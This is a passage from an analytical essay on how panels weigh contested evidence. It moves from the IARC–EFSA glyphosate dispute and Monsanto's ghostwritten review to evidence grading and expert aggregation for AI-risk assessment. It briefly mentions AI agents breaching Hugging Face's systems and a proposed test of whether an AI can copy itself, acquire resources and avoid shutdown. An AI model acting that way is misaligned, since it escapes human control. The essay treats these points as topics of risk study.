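But the extra animal studies explain less than one might expect. Several members of the working group and other scientists later reviewed EFSA's descriptions of them, and noted that in each of the three extra mouse studies at least one kind of tumour became significantly more common as the dose rose. If they are right, these confidential studies would have supported IARC's conclusion about animals. Three of these scientists, including Portier, disclosed that they were advising a law firm involved in glyphosate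 lawsuits. By contrast, the German institute that drafted EFSA's assessment described the confidential tests for DNA damage as overwhelmingly negative, but nobody outside the regulators could check this.

The choice of statistical test mattered more for the animal evidence. Toxicologists usually give several groups of animals different doses. A pairwise test compares each dosed group with the undosed one, and a trend test checks whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all groups. IARC's group gave weight to trends, while EFSA gave weight to the lack of significant pairwise differences.

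Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory has four groups of 50 mice. It finds no tumours in the undosed and low-dose groups, one in the middle group and three in the high-dose group. A pairwise test compares the high-dose group with the undosed one. If the chemical does nothing, the chance that all three tumours would fall in the high-dose group is

$$\frac{50}{100} \times \frac{49}{99} \times \frac{48}{98} \approx 12\%$$

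This is well above the usual cut-off of 5%, so the pairwise result is not significant. A trend test on the same mice uses all four tumours. It scores each tumour from 0 for an undosed mouse to 3 for a high-dose mouse, which gives a total of 11 out of a possible 12. Chance alone would produce a total that high only about 2% of the time, so the trend is significant.

Trend tests are better at detecting rare tumours, which favours IARC's approach. EFSA also had good reason to be cautious. A laboratory that checks 40 kinds of tumour at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even from a harmless chemical, so it makes sense to ask whether the same tumour turns up in other studies. EFSA found that the results were inconsistent, that the increases were slight and occurred only at very high doses, and that the tumour rates fell within the range seen in untreated animals from earlier experiments.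 IARC's defenders replied that only one of the disputed mouse studies used the same strain as those earlier animals, and that study appeared more than ten years after the comparison data.

The two agencies also interpreted the studies of people differently. One large study followed farmers and other pesticide users over time and found no clear link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The rate among glyphosate users was 1.1 times that of other participants, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9. But the study included only 92 cases and a median follow-up of less than seven years, which is a short time for a cancer to develop. Other studies compared patients' past pesticide use with that of people who were not ill. One pooled analysis of this kind had 650 cases and suggested a link, but patients looking for a reason for their illness may remember more exposure than healthy people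 do. IARC's group considered the best of these studies informative, whereas the German institute called them all "not reliable".

Finally, the agencies' questions differed a little. EFSA was judging pure glyphosate, the substance that the EU approves, while IARC also considered studies of weedkillers that combine it with other ingredients. The distinction between hazard and risk explains less of the dispute than people often suggest. In the EU a separate body, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), assesses hazard, and its experts also decided in 2022 that glyphosate did not warrant a cancer classification.

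Each rule about evidence had a drawback. Anyone could look up IARC's sources, but companies could not have a sound confidential study counted unless they released it. Relying on published studies may also overstate danger, because a paper that finds a danger is usually easier to publish than one that finds nothing. EFSA saw more of the evidence, but its 2015 documents had almost all the references blacked out and named no authors, so outsiders had to take much of its conclusion on trust.

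EFSA has since become more open. EFSA's *Glyphosate* describes how a group of companies applied in 2019 to renew glyphosate's approval and had to submit studies. The companies posted their submission on their own website, and EFSA published the comments, the experts' meeting reports and an assessment of about 11,000 pages. Few people will read all of it, but critics who suspect an error can now look for it.

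### The review that Monsanto helped to write

In 2000 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) describes an email that came out during a lawsuit in 2017, in which a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

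The journal retracted the review only in November 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of its two chief editors, said that nobody had raised the matter with him until that year, when the researchers Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes asked for a retraction. They had found that the review was in the most cited 0.1% of glyphosate articles and that people kept citing it uncritically after 2017. Van den Berg objected to the unacknowledged company writers and to the review's reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* quotes his notice as saying that the editors had "lost confidence in the results and conclusions of the article".

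The review acknowledged significant contributions from Monsanto's scientists, as Bayer pointed out in reply, but a reader would hardly guess from this that the company's employees had written parts of the text.

Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) made a stronger defence in *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. The 66 signatories pointed out that the retraction notice identified no scientific error. They argued that Monsanto could not have shown the review's authors the missing studies, because these belonged to competitors, and that the review had disclosed the gap. Later reviewers who did see those studies reached similar conclusions. EFSA said in 2017 that ghostwriting of the review would not have changed its own assessment.

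These are fair points about glyphosate, but some of the later reviews are weaker support than the editorial suggests. It cites a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim, who also signed the editorial, and a 2016 report by expert panels, with Williams as first author. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that had asked for the papers in that report's series to be retracted, reports that the journal instead published an "Expression of Concern" because the authors had not accurately disclosed Monsanto's involvement. The signatories object that a fund linked to campaigns for lawsuits against industry paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's work. An assessor should know that too, but the funding of the research that drew attention to Monsanto's email does not change what the email says.

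Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer, and the retraction doesn't settle the question. It matters to assessment bodies because a panel that read Monsanto's studies and treated the 2000 review as a separate opinion would have counted the company's view twice. The panel could not have known this from the list of authors, and peer review hadn't caught it either.

### Where regulators and courts stand

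The Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research centre, published *Carcinogenic effects of long-term exposure from prenatal life to glyphosate* (2025), a study in rats that reported increases in several kinds of tumour, some at doses the EU considers safe. The European Commission asked ECHA and EFSA to examine it. According to EFSA's *1st Working Group meeting on Global Glyphosate Study* (2026), the agencies obtained the raw data and questioned the institute on many details, including the rats' drinking water and the diagnosis of leukaemia. They learned, for example, that the pathologists had known which animals had received glyphosate. The institute said this followed US National Toxicology Program guidance, because pathologists need to compare dosed animals with undosed ones.

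ECHA's committee concluded on 8 September 2026 that the study did not change its view (Henderson, 2026, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*). It expected to publish its full reasons in a few months. The EU's approval of glyphosate runs until December 2033.

The US Environmental Protection Agency has long held that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in people, but is reassessing the chemical. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) reports that the new assessment will not rely on the retracted review. In August 2026, EPA (2026) asked anyone submitting a published study to include the underlying data or explain how to get them. It expected to finish the assessment by the end of the year, but a month later *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study* (Neeley, 2026) gave the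 date as early 2027.

Another part of the American government has been less reassuring. NIEHS, the federal institute for environmental health, says that the health department asked its scientists in late 2025 to review the evidence on glyphosate and cancer. Bucher, Urich and colleagues (2026) note in *Glyphosate Systematic Review Protocol* that they first planned to reach formal conclusions about the level of evidence, then turned the project into papers for journals. According to the results, released in November 2026, glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", but the effects were generally small and not every study found them.

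The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) presented these reviews as sharply at odds with the EPA's position. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, read them as broadly agreeing with it, because the two best studies of people showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. The reviews' wording is closer to Health Nerd's reading, although their "may be" leaves more room for concern than the EPA's "not likely". The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., has argued for years that glyphosate is dangerous, so his department's scientists had more reason to overstate the danger than to play it down. That makes their caution easier to believe.

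Court results are much weaker evidence about the science, although both sides quote them. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that people cannot sue under state law over the lack of a cancer warning on Roundup. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas) explains that the Court was deciding whether a state may demand a warning that the federal regulator has not required. In November a Missouri judge approved a settlement under which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion. *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer* (Lieb, 2026) reports that people have made about 200,000 claims, that Bayer denies Roundup causes cancer, and that a jury sided with the company in October. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because fighting so many claims is expensive even if it wins, so an assessor can learn very little from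 the payment.

### What only the developer can see

AI developers control more of the evidence about their products than Monsanto did about glyphosate. A university can buy glyphosate and feed it to rats, but it can't study an unreleased AI model unless the developer lets it, and it can't see what millions of customers ask a released one to do. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to governments are using AI tools to help with cyberattacks, citing security analyses by AI companies. The companies are well placed to notice such attacks in their own records, and outsiders mostly have to rely on their accounts.

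Pesticide rules also limit companies more than AI rules usually do. A pesticide company pays for its safety studies, but regulators tell it which ones to submit, and international guidelines cover details such as how to dose the animals. The EU's assessors then check the results. An AI developer often chooses the test, runs it, and decides when to stop and what to publish, and each of these choices can bias the result even if no one lies.

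The International AI Safety Report uses an asterisk to mark a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or employs more than half of its authors. Other bodies should copy this, because it takes almost no effort and doesn't keep useful evidence out. But it misses many other interests. If four of a paper's ten authors work for a developer, the paper gets no asterisk, even if those four ran all the experiments. Nor does a paper get one if it comes from a professor who receives free computing from a developer, a think tank that depends on a foundation worried about AI, or a ministry that wants to attract data centres.

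Very different company papers also get the same asterisk. One developer may publish its test questions, code and full results, while another publishes two sentences saying that its model passed. A paper in which a company admits that its own safeguards failed gets the asterisk too, although the company had good reason not to disclose the failure. And an asterisk beside one reference doesn't show how far a conclusion depends on company evidence. If 12 of the 15 sources behind a finding come from developers, the report should include that count next to the finding.

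Tucker and colleagues criticise the UN panel on the same point. They say it warns about developers assessing their own systems, yet bases its claims about what AI can do largely on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. They argue that a body can't call such evidence a structural weakness and then use it without explaining how it corrects for the problem.

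The panel could reasonably answer that it had little else to use, and that criticising a source doesn't oblige anyone to ignore it. The complaint is also stronger for evidence that outsiders can't check. Once a model is on sale, they can often check a benchmark score by running the same questions, and a developer that inflated its score would risk embarrassment, but they usually can't check a claim about how the model behaved before its release. Still, the critics are right to ask for an explanation of the correction, which the panel could have given in a page or two.

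### Four rules for admitting evidence

An assessment body that receives a developer's test result has roughly four options.

| Rule | Closest example | What it gains | What it costs when models change within months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude unpublished evidence | IARC | Anyone can check the sources | The panel loses usage records and much of what developers know about their newest models |
| Admit it and mark it | International AI Safety Report | Speed | Readers have to decide how far to discount it |
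| Admit it only with access to the data | The EU's review of the Ramazzini study | Outsiders can find mistakes | The review may take longer than the model stays in use |
| Require independent replication | IARC's usual standard for sufficient animal evidence in one species | The finding no longer rests on one source | The longest wait, and the developer has to cooperate |

Excluding unpublished evidence works better for assessing a chemical such as glyphosate than for assessing AI. If IARC leaves out an unpublished study of a chemical this year, a later review can still use it once it is published, but an AI panel that relied only on published evidence would often be describing last year's models. The rule also lets a developer keep an awkward result out of the assessment by not publishing it, and an international panel has no legal power to demand the result.

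Marking evidence as coming from an interested party is the only one of the four approaches that causes no delay. But it leaves readers to decide how much to discount the evidence, and the experiments on doctors and journal reviewers suggest that even professionals misjudge this when they learn who paid.

Reviewing raw data can take months. The EU agencies received Ramazzini's raw data on 10 October 2025, and ECHA's committee announced its conclusion almost 11 months later. An AI developer may replace a model within that time. Companies are also not the only ones that want to keep data confidential. Ramazzini, which does not sell weedkiller, asked the agencies to keep some of its data on undosed rats private because it had not yet published them. Some AI test materials may need to stay confidential because they could help someone build a weapon. A panel can still examine confidential material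 by sending two or three reviewers to read it on the developer's premises, and it can publish a list of what they asked for and what the developer refused.

Replication is faster in AI than in toxicology. The Ramazzini experiment began in November 2019 and the results appeared in June 2025. A laboratory can rerun an automated test of an AI model in days, and even a trial with human volunteers may take only a couple of months. Most of the delay comes from getting access to the model, so a panel should arrange this in advance. It could tell developers that it will give little weight to a safety result unless they keep the tested version available to outside testers for six months.

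No single rule works for every claim, so a panel can use several. By default, it can admit all evidence from interested parties and label it as such. When a finding depends on a result that suits the company behind it, the panel should ask for the data. When a developer's result would reassure governments about a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, the panel should ask for replication and describe the question as open until that is done. Because waiting for confirmation could do harm, the panel should accept a company's warning about its own product more quickly, unless the warning also advertises the product.

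### A provenance grade

An asterisk shows who wrote a piece of evidence, but readers also need to know what others have been able to check. A letter beside each important piece of evidence could show this.

| Grade | What people without a stake in the result have done |
|---|---|
| A | Repeated the test on the same version of the system and got a similar result |
| B | Examined the raw data and the method |
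| C | Nothing so far, but the source has published enough for them to repeat the test |
| D | Nothing, and the source has published too little for anyone to try |

After the letter grade, the panel would note whether the result suits the source, hurts it or does some of both. Each grade would apply to one result, not to an organisation, so the same company could have an A and a D on one page. The panel would grade results from campaign groups, universities and governments on the same terms. The 2000 review of Roundup appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but it would have received a D, marked as suiting its source, because it relied on studies that outsiders couldn't read.

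Suppose that a chatbot's developer runs the trial of whether the chatbot helps untrained people with laboratory tasks. The threshold for real help is ten percentage points. Of the 150 people in each group, 30 (20%) succeed with a search engine and 39 (26%) with the chatbot. The developer publishes a short summary reporting no statistically significant difference. The panel gives this a D and notes that the finding suits the developer.

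The developer's statement is accurate, but it doesn't show that the chatbot gives no real help. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$6 \pm 1.96 \times 100 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{150} + \frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{150}} \approx 6 \pm 9.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

The true difference could therefore be anywhere from slightly below zero to more than 15 points, and the panel's threshold is well inside that range.

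The panel then gets access to the raw data. Its statistician notices that 20 people in the chatbot group never managed to log in, and that none of them completed the tasks. The 39 people who did complete them make up 30% of the 130 who could use the chatbot, which is ten points above the search-engine group and just reaches the threshold. The 30% figure may be too high, because people who can't log in may also be worse at following instructions, and the search-engine group still includes people like that. The panel should report both this figure and the original one. The evidence is now a B, and it is much less favorable to the developer.

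Suppose a government institute then repeats the trial with 600 people in each group and a working login, and 20% succeed with the search engine and 31% with the chatbot. The difference is 11 points, with an interval from about 6 to 16. The developer's trial gives a similar result once the panel accounts for the login problem, so the panel can report an A and say that the chatbot probably gives real help.

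The panel should print the model's version and the test date beside the grade, since a claim about a later version needs its own grade. A conclusion that draws on several results should carry the lowest grade among those it needs. If an estimate of attack risk depends on both an A-graded test of the chatbot's laboratory advice and a D-graded claim about how many customers ask for such advice, the estimate should get a D. Otherwise the A could make the weaker claim seem more credible than it is.

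## Combining the judgements of experts who disagree

A panel can define its claim carefully, choose good experts and grade the evidence, and still find that three of those experts put the chance of some AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. It then has five main options: keep them talking until they agree, hold a vote, average their estimates, average them with more weight for experts who do well on test questions, or publish all three estimates. The choice of average can make a large difference. Here the mean is about 7%, while the median is 1%.

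### Discussion and voting

Nearly every assessment body starts with discussion, partly because some disagreements arise only from an expert misreading the question. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked 22 specialists how far melting ice sheets would raise the sea. The specialists could discuss the questions in their groups first, but two still misinterpreted part of the questionnaire, and the organisers had to leave out the affected answers.

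Discussion also favours people who are famous or stubborn. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn about dominating personalities and halo effects, in which people defer to a reputation instead of an argument. If all three experts say 1% after a long discussion, readers can't tell whether two of them learned something or just gave up.

Two procedures let experts exchange reasons while still forming their judgements privately. In one, the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. A facilitator then circulates a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and everyone answers again, usually for two or three rounds. Participants don't know which answers came from the most prominent experts, but they may still move towards the middle of the group's answers simply because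 it is the middle.

The other procedure is IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts each make a private estimate, discuss why their answers differ, and then make a second private estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates mathematically. For each quantity, the experts usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. IDEA doesn't require the experts to agree, so it suits a panel whose members have argued in public for years.

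A vote is quick and suits categories such as IARC's four groups, but it discards most of what the experts know. It also gives whoever words the motion a lot of influence over the result. Among the three experts, the motion "the risk is above 5%" fails by two votes to one, while "the risk is above 0.5%" passes by two to one.

Votes can also contradict each other. Suppose a catastrophe will happen if an AI system can do something and somebody will try to use it that way. One expert accepts both statements, another accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. Each statement wins by two votes to one, yet two of the three experts reject the conclusion that follows from them. A panel that votes should therefore decide in advance whether to vote on the statements or on the conclusion.

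### Which average?

Equal-weight averaging is the simplest way to combine experts' numbers. Williams (2020) notes in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that one advantage is not having to work out the weights. The panel still has to choose which kind of average to use.

| Rule | Estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 20% | If the highest rises to 40% | If the lowest falls to 0.001% |
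|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 7.0% | 13.7% | 7.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |

To get the geometric mean of odds, the panel converts each probability into odds (20% is 1 to 4), multiplies the odds together and takes the cube root, because there are three experts:

$$\sqrt[3]{\frac{1}{999} \times \frac{1}{99} \times \frac{1}{4}} \approx 0.0136$$

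Converting back gives 0.0136 / 1.0136, or 1.3%.

The arithmetic mean is correct if one of the three experts is right and the panel has no idea which. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is then about $70 billion, almost all of it because the most worried expert might be right. The geometric mean treats a drop from 1% to 0.1% as equal in size to a rise from 1% to about 9%, since each changes the odds tenfold. The median ignores how far the highest and lowest estimates are from the middle one, so it would still be 1% if the most worried expert said 90%.

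Interested parties can exploit these differences. A campaigner who knows the panel will use the arithmetic mean can double the result by doubling an already high estimate. A developer's scientist can barely lower the arithmetic mean, but can pull the geometric mean down to 0.3% by writing 0.001% instead of 0.1%, and few readers would notice the difference between such small numbers. The panel should choose its rule before anyone submits an estimate, and publish the separate estimates so that readers can try another rule. For a catastrophe that governments might pay to prevent, the arithmetic mean seems the best default, because it doesn't let one very confident sceptic outweigh everyone else.

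Averaging experts' ranges can also mislead. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that an event will happen between 2030 and 2034, and another is equally sure that it will happen between 2060 and 2064. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2045 to 2049, a period both consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities for each year instead keeps two separate peaks. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) discuss this problem in *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, a reply to critics of an earlier ice-sheet study. Colson and Cooke (2017) report in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that averaging the ends produced ranges that failed a standard test of accuracy in 18 of 33 expert panels.

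### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method for giving better experts more weight. Besides the questions the panel cares about, experts answer test questions from their field. They don't know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

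These three values divide the possible answers into four bands. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the bands 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers count how often they actually do. With *M* test questions, and with *s* for the share of true answers in a band and *p* for the share expected there, they calculate

$$T = 2M \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

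*T* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as the difference between them increases. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Organisers read it from a standard statistical curve, the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the method also scores information. For each question, the organisers take the span of all the experts' values and the true answer, and add 10% at each end. For a percentage they can simply use 0 to 100. If *r* is the share of this span that a band covers, the information score for the question is

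$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

An expert who spreads the probability evenly over the whole span scores zero, and narrower ranges usually score higher. The organisers average this score over the questions and multiply it by the calibration score. They give no weight to anyone whose calibration is below a cut-off, and divide each remaining product by their total so the weights add up to 100%.

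The table shows three invented experts who answered ten test questions about percentages. For simplicity, each gives the same three values every time.

| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bands | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| The three values | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 47, 50, 53 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 | 2.21 |
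| Product | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The truth fell outside Carla's 90% ranges six times out of ten, even though she sounds the most precise. Anna is better calibrated than Ben but less informative, so the two get about equal weight. Suppose the panel now asks whether more than half of untrained people could finish a laboratory task with a chatbot's help. Anna and Ben each put the chance at 5%, and Carla puts it at 95%. Weighting all three experts equally gives 35%, while Cooke's weights give 5%.

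Organisers can use a cut-off other than 0.05, and they often try every possible value and keep the one that gives the pooled answers the highest product score. A cut-off also gives experts a reason to be honest, because in the long run they can maximise their expected weight only by stating what they believe. An expert with zero weight still contributes to the discussion and helps to set the span.

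The test questions need as much care as the claim itself. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a typical workshop, in the same format as the real questions. The best are predictions in the same field whose outcomes will be known soon after the meeting. Questions that only test memory are a poor choice, since the aim is to measure how well people judge what they don't know.

### Do performance weights work?

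Experts vary enough in accuracy to make testing them worthwhile. Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts from studies before 2006 had calibration scores below 0.05. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate.

It is harder to show that the weights improve answers to the real questions, because the true answers seldom become known. In a 2017 study, Colson and Cooke hid about 20% of the test questions, calculated weights from the rest, and scored the pooled answers on the hidden ones, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights got a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

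Performance weighting had the advantage because it produced narrower ranges. Its answers were about twice as informative as those from equal weights, but their calibration scores on hidden questions were only about 75% as high. That is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate of how fast a valve wears out. A panel on catastrophic risk may prefer the wider range, because a range that excludes the truth could do more harm than a vague one.

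*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons judged Cooke's method by Cooke's own formula, and on the same questions that had set the weights. Testing the method on hidden questions, which are not used to set the weights, answers the second part of this objection. On the first part, Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the performance-weighted midpoint was closer to the truth than the equal-weight midpoint in 74% of 75 million predictions on hidden questions. Those predictions reused the same few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. Cooke also has an interest in his method's success, though the data are available for others to check.

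Other researchers got less favourable results by hiding one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that this test is biased. They imagine a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times, with one expert who gives heads an 80% chance and another who gives it 20%. The two deserve equal weight. But if the analyst hides one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight based on the remaining tosses, and their combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. Hiding a head causes the opposite error, so the combined forecast looks bad whichever toss the analyst hides. The reply is convincing about that test, but hiding two questions out of ten still leaves some of the bias.

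A more practical difficulty arises when experts are scored on only a few questions. Hanea and Nane say that a difference like the one between Anna's 0.83 and Ben's 0.39 shouldn't count as evidence that Anna is much better calibrated, but the weights still depend on it. If two of the true answers had been slightly higher, Ben would also have scored 0.83 and received about two thirds of the weight.

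The formula also assumes that the test questions are independent, but they may share a cause. If ten questions ask about AI test scores in the same year, one unexpected advance can push all ten answers above experts' ranges, and the formula will count one surprise as ten mistakes. In the simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), the formula rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Adding questions doesn't solve this, because if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand questions carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

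Performance weights are most useful when a panel suspects that some of its experts are unreliable but can't tell which. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) describes a test with language models as the experts. Majority voting and equal averaging did well when all the models were strong but became fragile when noisy models were added, and Cooke's weights helped identify the noisy ones. Language models are not scientists, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic in Carla's case.

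### The ice-sheet panels and the IPCC

Climate science offers an instructive example of an assessment body deciding what to do with pooled expert judgement. Computer models of ice sheets leave out some processes that could raise sea levels quickly, such as the collapse of tall ice cliffs. Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist at the University of Bristol, has twice used Cooke's method to pool specialists' estimates of the ice sheets' total contribution to sea-level rise.

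For the second study, in 2018, 13 experts met for two days in Washington and nine met for two days near London. They answered the test questions and the real ones privately, saw provisional pooled results the next day, and could change their answers, though few did. The organisers set a cut-off of 0.01, partly to keep experts from both meetings in the pool. Only eight of the 22 received any weight, six from the Washington meeting and two from the one near London.

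Bamber and colleagues estimated that if the world warmed by 5 °C, ice sheets would add a median of 51 cm to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. For 2 °C of warming, the estimates were 26 cm and 81 cm. The experts' uncertainty had grown since the first study, which the researchers attribute partly to a better understanding of how complicated the problem is. An AI panel shouldn't assume that its experts will converge as research advances.

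Cooke's weights may not have been the best choice for this subject. Equal weights did better in seven of the cross-validation studies, including an earlier ice-sheet panel of ten experts, where the difference was small.

The IPCC used the 2018 results in its sixth assessment but kept them separate from its main projections. Grandey, Dauwels and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion of Probabilistic Projections of Sea-Level Rise*, explain that the IPCC had four sets of projections. It had medium confidence in two, which relied on groups of computer models, and low confidence in the others, one from a model that included collapsing ice cliffs and one from Bamber's experts. The IPCC took its likely range, which covers the middle two thirds of the possibilities, from the medium-confidence pair. In a chart comparing projections, it shaded the low-confidence ones lightly and attributed the spread to low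 agreement about how ice sheets behave. In its synthesis report, it drew a high-end projection as a dashed line outside the likely range because it could not rule that projection out.

The separation was honest, but under high emissions it left the chance of the sea rising by more than a metre by 2100 anywhere from 2% to 51%, depending on the method. The IPCC also didn't give the range covering the middle 90% of the distribution, which people who build flood barriers need. Grandey and colleagues later supplied one by following the computer models in the middle of the distribution and the most extreme of the four projections towards its ends. They put the chance of more than a metre at 16%. Their rule also involves judgement, but they state it openly, so others can object to it.

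### Surveys of AI researchers

The ice-sheet studies scored their experts, and a large assessment body used the results. AI has nothing comparable. It has several big surveys, which in effect give every respondent equal weight. The best known is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those contacted.

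The survey answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap can't reflect a real difference between the two events.

A similar problem affects the question about extinction. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control the AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, yet the median estimate was 5% for the first and 10% for the second. The means were between about 14% and 19%, so journalists could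 truthfully report figures that differed by a factor of three or more.

These numbers are now mainly a record of what researchers believed in 2023. When the same team asked the question about tasks a year earlier, the combined forecast was 2060, compared with 2047 in 2023. Because the forecast moved by 13 years in one year, an assessment that cites it should give its date.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, started a better kind of survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It repeatedly surveys the same group of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry, along with a group of superforecasters, who have done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. The organisers can see who changes their mind and, eventually, who was right, since many of the questions will have known answers within a few years. In the first results,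 from November 2025, the typical expert expected much faster progress than the public did but slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies. Differences between the professions were small.

### A tournament and how its forecasts fared

The same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. They forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their answers. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The two groups' forecasts moved only slightly closer together over the months of argument.

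By 2025 the institute could score the short-term questions. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. Several AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by then. Superforecasters had put the chance of any system doing so by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. The experts were also closer on several other AI tests, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects. People who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly.

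The Olympiad result is evidence for the experts, who had considered it nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters had. But Calleo's warning applies here. The Olympiad and the other AI tests largely reflect one surprise, that AI improved faster than almost anyone expected. A panel therefore shouldn't count each test as a separate success for the experts, or dismiss the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction because of them.

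### Why the experts disagree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together for two months. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much during the project.

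The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about 1 percentage point. The 2026 breach of Hugging Face's systems by AI agents bears on part of this question, so a panel could ask people from both camps how much, if at all, it changed their estimates.

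The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would have severely bad effects on humanity within a thousand years. They therefore disagreed largely about how soon and in what way AI could cause such effects.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without needing anyone's cooperation. They used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. The optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about current facts. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample of experts, and what people say in an interview may not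 be what convinced them, but the conclusion has support from two very different methods.

In podcast debates about AI companions, one guest cited measured reductions in loneliness. Another accepted those findings but doubted that relief from an artificial partner was the good that people wanted. Averaging the experts' probabilities can't settle a disagreement like this, so a panel should check what kind of disagreement it has before it combines any numbers, and describe disagreements about values or definitions in words.

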